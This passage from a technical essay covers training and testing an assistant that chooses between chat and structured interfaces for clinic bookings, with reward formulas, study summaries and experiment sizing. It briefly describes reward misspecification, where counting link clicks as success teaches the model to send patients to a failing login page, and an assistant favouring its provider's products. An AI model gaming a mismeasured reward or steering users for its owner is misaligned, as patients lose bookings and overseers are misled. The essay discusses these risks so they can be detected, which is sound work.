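The labels are harder to fix because a log records only what happened after the response the assistant gave. If a patient booked by text in three minutes, there is no record of how long the form would have taken. People who label the conversations have to guess, and their guesses may reflect their own taste in interfaces. The classifier's choice can also conflict with the model's response, so that a form opens below a message asking for the same details.

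A business that rents its model from another company may have only these two methods available. They are also easy to inspect, and if the assistant redirects too many people, the clinic can raise the threshold the same day.

### Supervised examples

A developer who can train the model can teach it to choose the interface. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects conversations, each paired with a good next response, and adjusts the model to make those responses more likely. The responses include any forms or buttons, so the model learns both when to show a form and what to write above it.

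People can write the examples, or a stronger model can produce them by following long instructions. In the second case, the developer trains the new model on the responses without the instructions, so that it follows the rules without being given them each time. Someone has to check the examples before training, because the new model will also learn any mistakes the instructions caused.

The mix of examples matters as much as their quality. A team that wants to teach redirects will probably collect conversations that need them, but those alone won't teach a model when to leave a conversation alone. Chen, Wu and Leskovec's models had a similar problem, at first holding back too often. The training set therefore needs many requests that plain text suits, including some that look as if they need a form. For example, a patient may list eight details but only want to know whether the clinic treats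 that kind of injury.

Supervised examples also show which response somebody chose but not how much better it was than the alternatives, so the model learns a near tie as firmly as an obvious case. They tend to come from conversations that went well, so if the model opens the wrong form and the patient closes it, the model may never have seen an example of what to do next.

### Why comparing finished answers favours attractive pages

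In preference training, raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then usually trains a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score *r*. The scores are meant to reproduce the raters' choices according to the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

The developer next trains the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The data are quick to collect because picking the better of two answers takes less time than writing a good one. Raters can also recognise a helpful layout that they couldn't have designed.

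Raters don't experience a response the way users do. Suppose a patient asks when the clinic closes on Friday, and the assistant can reply with either a single sentence or a page showing the whole week's opening hours, a map and a button for directions. Six in ten raters prefer the page, understandably, because it contains the answer and looks more helpful. But the page takes 45 seconds to appear, and the raters saw it already finished.

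A preference of 60% to 40% gives the page a lead in reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In the ideal outcome of this kind of training,

new odds of a page = old odds × e^((*r*_page − *r*_text)/β),

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to make a page for 10% of such questions will now make one for almost 87%. A mild preference among raters has become a habit, and four raters in ten disagreed with it in the first place.

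If the developer subtracts 0.15 from the reward for every ten seconds of waiting, the 45-second wait lowers the page's reward by 0.68. That leaves it 0.27 below the text reply's, and the model makes a page less than 1% of the time. How often the model makes a page therefore depends almost entirely on whether the reward includes a penalty for the wait. Both the preference and the penalty are invented, but the raters in Google's study, who also saw only finished pages, preferred them even more strongly than this example assumes.

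Raters who don't have to act on an answer may not notice that a button doesn't work or that a calculator gives the wrong total. Digital Matters warns office staff that the tools in ChatGPT look finished and official, and advises checking their arithmetic before it goes into a budget. A rater comparing dozens of answers has less reason to check the arithmetic than an employee whose budget depends on it.

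Developers can keep preference training and change what raters do. Raters could start with a goal, receive each of two responses at its real speed, use it to finish the task, and only then choose between them. Letting raters bring their own requests would also help, since generated interfaces had a much smaller lead when Chen and colleagues did this. These changes make each comparison slower and more expensive, so developers who adopt them might as well record whether raters finished the task.

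### NJFun learns when to ask an open question

Reinforcement learning can use that record directly. The system tries different responses, observes the results and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Singh, Litman and colleagues applied it to a choice much like the one between chat and a form in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Their telephone system, NJFun, suggested things to do in New Jersey. It had to fill three fields (the type of activity, the place and the time of day) and decide how open-ended its questions should be.

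NJFun described each moment of a call, or state, by seven features:

- whether it had greeted the caller
- which field it was working on
- whether it had a value for that field
- how confident the speech recogniser was in the value, or whether the caller had confirmed or rejected it
- how many times it had asked
- whether it had been listening for an open or a restricted answer
- whether an earlier field had caused trouble

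In 42 of the possible states, the researchers thought either of two actions could be sensible, and they let NJFun learn which was better. It could ask an open question, such as "How may I help you?", or a restricted one that asked for a particular field. When it had to ask again, it could request only the missing field or invite the caller to add others. After hearing a value, it could ask the caller to confirm it or move on. Two options in each of 42 states make 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies, too many to test one by one.

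To collect data, 54 people made 311 calls to a version that picked between the two actions at random. The reward came at the end of each call. It was +1 if NJFun had searched its database with exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. From these calls, the researchers estimated how often each action in each state led to each next state. They could then calculate the value of every action:

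*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

*R* is any immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The sum covers every possible next state *s*′, weighted by its probability, and assumes the system takes the best available action *a*′ from there on. An open question that gets no immediate reward can therefore have a high value if it often leads to a successful call. The calculation works with only 311 calls because every call provides evidence about each state it passes through.

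The learned policy began with an open question and became more restrictive if the system had to ask again. It generally asked for confirmation when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the threshold differed between fields. A designer might have guessed the general pattern, but probably not those differences.

When 21 new people made 124 calls to the trained version, the completion rate was 64%, compared with 52% in the training calls. That gain narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A score that gave partial credit for getting some of the three fields right rose from 1.72 to 2.18 out of 3, which was a significant difference. But callers' opinions of the system hardly changed, which is another reason to train on completion if completion is the goal.

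The 52% comes from a system that chose at random, so the gain doesn't show how much better NJFun was than a carefully designed script. Singh and colleagues also compared NJFun with several fixed policies from earlier work, and it performed better, but they could judge each policy only by the few training calls that happened to follow it.

NJFun's way of collecting data is still useful. It randomised only the choices where its designers considered both options reasonable. A clinic could likewise show the calendar to a random half of the patients who ask about two days, but it should never randomise how it collects card numbers. The clinic should also record the probability of each choice. If the assistant showed the calendar in one in ten of these conversations, a developer can count each conversation with the calendar ten times when estimating what would happen if every patient got it. The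 estimate will be noisy if few conversations included the calendar, but this method solves the problem of logs that contain only one of the two options.

### CollabLLM rewards the rest of the conversation

NJFun could learn from a few hundred calls because it had few states. A language model takes free text as input, so hardly any two conversations are in the same state. Training one therefore takes many more attempts than a clinic could ask of its patients, but simulated users can supply them.

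In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training rewards each reply on its own, which encourages a model to give a full answer immediately even when asking a question first would serve the user better. Their method instead scores a reply by how well the conversation goes afterward.

1. The model writes several possible replies at one point in a conversation.
2. For each reply, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. It knows the user's goal, which the assistant doesn't.
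3. The researchers score each continued conversation. The score combines the quality of the final result with a rating from a language model for how well the assistant interacted, and subtracts a charge for length, since the user has to read everything.
4. They repeat the second and third steps and average the scores, because the same reply can lead to different conversations.
5. They use the averages to train the model, either by treating the best and worst replies as a preference pair or by reinforcement learning.

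A clarifying question can score well here because the score includes the better document or program that the user ends up with. A rater who judged the question as an answer would give it a low score.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on document writing, programming and mathematics. On average, its task performance was 18.5% higher than that of the comparison models, and language-model judges rated its interactivity 46.3% higher. The interactivity result is less impressive because a similar rating was part of the training reward. A test in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant is better evidence. The trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

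CollabLLM did not train a model to choose between interfaces, but a developer could extend the method by letting the simulated user press buttons and fill in forms. Making that user realistic would be difficult. A language model playing a patient doesn't get tired of typing, overlook a small button or give up at a login page unless a developer builds in these behaviors. An assistant trained with users who never gave up would learn to hand people off too readily, so its developer should take dropout rates and typing times from real users, such as those in Beam's survey experiment.

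### One booking, three responses

In this invented example, a patient writes, "I need physio for my knee next week, after work, but not on Tuesday." The assistant produces three responses, and a simulated patient with the same details and preferences continues from each. The reward is

*R* = 300*C* − *T* − *S*.

*C* is 1 if the clinic's test calendar ends up with an appointment that meets the patient's requirements, and 0 otherwise. *T* is the number of seconds the patient spends on the task, excluding the switching cost, *S*, which is also in seconds and is counted separately. The 300 means that a correct booking is worth five minutes of the patient's time.

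| Response | Outcome | *C* | *T* | *S* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, asking for one missing detail at a time | Correct booking | 1 | 110 | 0 | 190 |
| In-chat form with the known details filled in | Correct booking | 1 | 45 | 10 | 245 |
| Handoff to the clinic's website | Patient gives up at the login page | 0 | 60 | 45 | −105 |

A common type of reinforcement learning compares each reward with the average for the group, which is 110 here. The form's reward is 135 above the average, the text's is 80 above and the handoff's is 215 below. Training therefore makes the form more likely, the text somewhat more likely and the handoff much less likely. As handoffs become rare, the average rises towards the rewards for text and the form, and training begins to favour the form over text as well.

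The developer has to vary the patients so that the model doesn't learn that handoffs are always bad. A patient who is already logged in to the clinic's website might need only 5 seconds to switch and 40 seconds there. That handoff earns 255, slightly more than the form. The model can learn to treat such patients differently if the conversation shows that they are logged in.

The penalty for switching matters most when the options are close. Suppose the assistant needs only a phone number, which takes 15 seconds to give in the chat and 12 on a form. Without the penalty, the form would score 288 and the chat 285. The 10-second penalty lowers the form's score to 278, so the chat scores higher and the patient avoids a needless redirect.

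Recording the outcome incorrectly can do more damage than choosing the wrong penalty. Many assistants can't see what happens on another website, so a developer might count a click on the link as a success. The failed handoff would then be recorded as a booking that took 5 seconds, plus 45 for switching. Its reward would be 250, more than the form's 245, and the model would learn to send patients to a login page where they give up. The outcome has to come from the clinic's calendar. If the clinic can't share it, the developer should leave those conversations out of the training or find another way to learn what happened.

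The formula also treats a wrong booking like no booking, although a patient who turns up on the wrong day is worse off than one who knows there is no appointment. Scoring a wrong booking −600, compared with 300 for a correct one, would fix this. A response that leads to a wrong booking 5% of the time would then average 45 points less than one that is always right, a difference nearly as large as the form's gain over text.

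Before scoring the responses, the developer should reject any that send the patient's symptoms to another company without asking permission.

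## Testing whether the assistant redirects well

An assistant can earn high rewards in training and still redirect patients badly, because the rewards come from simulated users or from the outcomes the developer managed to record. A separate test should measure whether the people it redirects are better off than if they had stayed in the chat. The test has six steps.

1. Collect requests, including pairs that are almost identical but call for different decisions.
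2. Randomly assign people to handle each kind of request by chat or with a structured interface, and record how they get on.
3. Label each kind of request as better in chat, better with structure, or about equal.
4. Run the assistant on the requests and count its right, needless and missed redirects.
5. Convert the counts into time gained and lost, using the share of each kind of request in real use.
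6. Release the behaviour, but keep withholding it from some users at random.

### Requests that differ in one detail

A random sample of real requests shows how often the assistant chooses well, but it can make a crude rule look like good judgment. For example, if most patients in the sample who name two days want to compare them, an assistant that only counts the days mentioned will usually choose well.

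Tests of language understanding have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to items from ten existing tests, usually to change the right answer. For example, changing "dogs" to "cats" made a true description of a photograph false. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items. For many of the tests, producing 1,000 items would take one person only about a week.

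A clinic could write pairs like these:

| First version | Second version | Expected decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The patient asks for Thursday's free times | The patient asks for free times on any day next week | Text; calendar |
| The patient gives eight details and asks for a booking | The patient gives the same details and asks whether the clinic treats such injuries | Prefilled form; text |
| The patient is logged in to the clinic's website | The patient has never used the website | Handoff; in-chat form |
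| The patient is typing at a desk | The patient is driving and using a speaker | Calendar; two or three times read aloud |
| "Could you show me Thursday's times?" | "What's free on Thursday?" | Text; text |

In the last pair, only the wording changes, so the decision should stay the same. But models can be very sensitive to wording. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Gong, Han and colleagues selected pairs of programming requests in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", switched a model from calling a tool to answering in text. Even in the requests before this selection, the kind of verb affected how often several models called a tool. "Discuss" is a reasonable clue that someone wants text, but a patient who writes "let's discuss Thursday's times" may still want to see a list.

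Gong and colleagues also found that the model's tendency to call tools came largely from the part of its instructions that explained how to format a call. A clinic should therefore test the assistant with the exact instructions and tools it will use, because adding a form to the list could change how often it shows any of them.

Sometimes the assistant should ask a question first. *RealControlBench* (2026) uses 8,100 pairs to test whether an assistant correctly chooses to call a tool, ask for missing information or do neither. When it should ask, a scripted user supplies the missing detail so the test can continue. A clinic could similarly script a patient who declines the calendar, and check that the assistant continues in text without offering it again.

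The assistant should get credit for a pair only if both decisions are right. If it ignores the detail that matters, it will make the same decision twice and get half the items right but none of the pairs. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one. Gardner and colleagues point out that sets of such pairs can show that a model has missed a distinction but can't confirm that it has learned it, because nobody can write every nearby variation.

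### Finding the right answer by experiment

The decisions in the table are only predictions. Experts can write good pairs, but they can't tell just by looking whether a calendar helps patients more than a few lines of text. In *AGENT A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) interviewed six professionals who regularly run large interface experiments. The professionals complained that many of these experiments fail, though presumably someone thought each change was worth building.

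The clinic can recruit people like its patients, give each a goal, and randomly assign them to chat or a structured interface. The goal should not be worded as a message they can paste into the chat. Both interfaces should use the same language model, so that differences between models don't affect the comparison.

The clinic should use its test calendar to check whether tasks were completed, because people often overlook mistakes. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (2026), 21 people each judged three answers about everyday decisions. One answer broke a stated requirement, and another contained a factual error. Six people noticed the broken requirement and one noticed the factual error.

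The clinic should measure time from the request to the finished booking, including page loads and logins. It should count wrong values even if the patient later corrects them. It should also analyze everyone in the group they were first assigned to, including people who close the form or give up, because otherwise a form that drives away impatient users will look fast.

Later regret is harder to measure. A patient may quickly book Thursday at 10:20, with no errors, and never learn that Friday at 17:30 was free. A few days later, the clinic could show both groups everything that had been available and ask whether they would have chosen differently. Some people will say yes just because they are looking at more options, so the clinic would need to compare the share who say yes in each group.

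Suppose 80% of people complete the booking by chat, and the clinic wants to detect a rise to 85% with the form. At the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power), each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900 people.

Detecting a rise to 90% would take about 200 people per group, and detecting a rise to 82% would take about 6,000. A clinic can't run a test like this for every request, so it has to combine similar requests and give them all the same label. Detecting a difference in time often takes fewer people. If completion times have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, about ten people per group are enough to detect the 78 seconds that the form saved in the earlier booking example.

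One or two people per request would be too few. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with language models on mathematics problems or documents. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same problem with the same model, and in 12 of those, only one reached the right answer.

Some kinds of request will show no clear difference even in a large experiment. The clinic should label these as ties and not count either choice as a mistake.

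### Counting the cost of needless redirects

In this illustrative example, a structured interface would serve the user better in 150 of 1,000 requests. The assistant redirects 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Precision is the share of its redirects that are correct. As in the earlier booking example, a correct redirect saves 68 seconds after switching, and an unnecessary one wastes 50. The last column shows the results if the assistant redirects 20% of the rest instead of 10%.

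| | Redirects 10% of the rest | Redirects 20% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Right redirects | 120 | 120 |
| Missed redirects | 30 | 30 |
| Needless redirects | 85 | 170 |
| Precision | 59% | 41% |
| Time gained | 8,160 seconds | 8,160 seconds |
| Time lost | 4,250 seconds | 8,500 seconds |
| Net result | 3,910 seconds saved | 340 seconds lost |

The first assistant saves only about four seconds per request, so it doesn't take many more mistakes to cancel the benefit. Redirects start to lose time overall when precision falls below 50/118, or 42%. This matches the threshold in the booking example because both use the same gain and loss.

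Overall accuracy would be a poor target. The first assistant makes the right decision in 88.5% of cases, but one that never redirected anyone would be right in 85% and save no time.

The result also depends on how common each kind of request is. If structure suited only 75 of the 1,000 requests, the first assistant would lose 545 seconds with the same rates of 80% and 10%. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, its precision would be 89%, much higher than its precision on real requests. The clinic should therefore measure the two rates on a random sample of real requests and use the pairs to find which distinctions the assistant misses.

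### What cheaper measures miss

Preference ratings measure what people like, which may not be what helps them complete a task. Leviathan and colleagues, for instance, showed raters finished pages, and the raters didn't have to wait for the pages or use them to get something done.

Clicks are easy to count but leave out typing, reading and waiting. In the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, the chat assistant saved clicks but did not measurably save time. The researchers argue that hybrid interfaces should be judged by effort, since a speed test would make them seem useless. That is reasonable if effort includes composing a message, but their count left that out. Their log also treated pages that opened automatically after the assistant's actions as pages the students had navigated to themselves.

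A short conversation may mean that the patient booked quickly or that the patient gave up. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately cut off simulated conversations early. The conversations then scored as more realistic on some of their measures, because the simulated users had been going on longer than real people do.

A language model can judge every conversation cheaply, but its ratings may be too high. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people act as customers of an airline or shop and then rate the assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as much more humanlike than the people did and overestimated how willing they would be to use it again, but it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded.

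Automatic checks of the result can be wrong too. The same study used a check that passed a conversation only if the final database exactly matched one expected outcome. People considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues blame the check, but the pilot with 21 people suggests users may also have missed some errors. When the check and the user disagree, someone should look at the booking. The patient may have chosen a different appointment that was just as good, or may not have noticed that the booked one was on the wrong day.

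### Do simulated users fail where real people fail?

Simulated users can hold thousands of conversations overnight and are most useful for ranking several versions of an assistant. Dou and colleagues gave a language model a profile of each real user and had it repeat that user's tasks. Ratings from these simulations correlated with people's ratings at 0.77 for mathematics and 0.70 for writing, at less than 3% of the cost. Without the profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. But these figures compare averages over groups of conversations, so a simulator could achieve them even if it failed on different requests than real people do.

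Simulated users also tend to make the assistant's job too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 31 models play the same customers as their human participants on 165 tasks. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with models. The models were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A simulated patient who immediately gives all eight details would make chat look better than it is for patients who don't. The researchers also tried a more realistic prompt on 50 tasks, but the success rates then matched people's less closely.

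Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that tests with simulated users can get an assistant's average success rate nearly right but get individual tasks wrong. They chose 18 shopping tasks whose success rates in simulation ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With participants in the United States, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time overall. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that had always failed in simulation, and only 39% of the time on those with a simulated rate of 60%. The gap between simulated and actual success rates averaged 15.1 percentage points across all levels of difficulty. Some of that gap is probably chance, since the simulated rates came from only five attempts per task. In a separate test on all 115 shopping tasks, changing the model that played the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage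 points.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. People caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, while simulated users caused 40% in theirs. This is a serious problem for testing redirects, because a good form may prevent the kind of misunderstanding that simulated users rarely have.

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) tested most directly whether simulators predict which conversations fail. Several simulators, most of them imitating the original user, repeated 483 human conversations from the same line of customer-service research. They scored between 0.32 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives successes and failures equal weight, where tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The paper's own method scored highest, but the same underlying model reached 0.56 without imitating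 the user. A perfect score isn't a fair standard, since two real people often get different results from the same request, but 0.62 is still too low for deciding which patients should get a form.

A team can't easily tell whether its simulator is good enough. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as changing their goal or telling them to accept broken work. Four existing methods for checking simulators detected six, six, five and none of the faults. Some of the overall scores went up when the simulated users accepted broken work. A new method by the same researchers detected all ten, though they designed it with such failures in mind. It was much better at comparing large groups of conversations than at judging single ones. Given one sound conversation and one faulty one, its best measure identified the sound one only 62% of the time.

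Lu and colleagues came closest to testing redirects because they compared two interfaces. They had 1,000 simulated shoppers use Amazon's website, half with the normal list of search filters and half with a shorter one. The shorter list led to more purchases both in this simulation and in a parallel experiment with two million people. But the simulated shoppers made only 414 purchases with the shorter list, compared with 403 with the normal one. Lu and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but with 500 shoppers in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The simulated shoppers also took about six actions per visit, compared with 16 for people, so they are a poor guide to what someone might discover by browsing.

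Simulated users are still useful for finding dead buttons, lost details and conversations that repeat without progress. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend following a broad simulation with a smaller test on people, using both easy and hard tasks, to check whether the main conclusions hold. If the two tests disagree about whether to redirect patients, the results from people should take precedence.

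### Withholding redirects after release

After release, the clinic can keep testing by sometimes withholding a redirect. When the assistant decides to open the form, the application either opens it or continues in the chat, at random. The clinic should never withhold redirects for payments or passwords.

Making the random choice at the moment the assistant wants to redirect is better than comparing all conversations with and without the feature. The assistant in the first example redirects 205 of every 1,000 requests, so a five-point rise in completion among those requests raises overall completion by only about one point. Detecting that would take about 47,000 conversations. Comparing only the conversations in which the assistant wanted to redirect requires 1,800 of them, which would take about 8,800 conversations to collect.

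This experiment can't find missed redirects, because it includes only cases where the assistant chose to redirect. To find them, the application can also offer the form in a small random share of conversations that the assistant would have kept in text.

The withheld group also makes the abandonment rate easier to interpret. If 30% of patients leave after the assistant sends them to the clinic's website, but 35% of similar patients leave when it keeps them in the chat, the handoff probably helped, even though the 30% looks like a failure on its own. The clinic should measure abandonment separately for each destination, since a good in-chat form can hide the losses from a bad login page in a combined rate.

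Returns to chat also need careful interpretation. A patient who closes the form after three seconds and repeats the question probably didn't want the form, but a patient who chooses a time on it and then asks the assistant about parking is using both interfaces as intended.

An average gain can hide harm to a smaller group. If completion rises by 3 points for 90% of patients and falls by 15 points for the other 10%, the average still rises by 1.2 points. Differences of this size are plausible. Seshadri and colleagues found that the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Simulated users also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so testing only with simulated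 users could miss the problem.

The clinic should compare results by age, language and use of assistive technology where patients have agreed to share this information. It can recruit volunteers for groups with few patients. Detecting a fall in the completion rate from 80% to 65% requires about 135 people in each arm of the experiment.

A provider can profit from where its assistant sends people, so the clinic should also check whether the assistant starts to favour the provider's own products. After each update, the clinic can run the assistant on a fixed set of requests with two suitable booking services, then repeat the test with the owners' names swapped. If the assistant's choice follows the provider's name instead of the better service, ownership is affecting that choice. The clinic should not rely solely on a simulated user or model judge from the same provider, since all four existing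 methods that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested failed to detect when a simulated user favoured one assistant.

### When to withdraw the behaviour

The team should decide before release what would make it withdraw the redirect, because afterwards it will be tempted to look for a measure on which the redirect still looks good.

The clearest reason to withdraw the redirect is that fewer people complete the task with it than without it. Suppose the clinic has 900 people in each group, and 78% finish with the redirect and 82% without. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.3 to 7.7 percentage points, so the clinic should withdraw the redirect even if patients say they like the form. It should do the same if the redirect takes people more time overall and doesn't improve completion, errors or regret.

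The team also has to choose the dates for this decision. If it checks every day and acts on the first bad result, it will eventually withdraw a useful redirect because of a chance result. But some failures are serious enough to act on at once, including sending symptoms to another company without permission, confirming an appointment that doesn't exist, and leaving a patient with no way back to the conversation.

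If the planned experiment ends without a clear result, the team should stop automatic handoffs, because they require a lot from users and haven't been shown to help. It could keep a button that users can easily ignore. If the redirect harms only one group or fails at only one destination, the team can withdraw it in that case and test a gentler version, such as offering the form without opening it.
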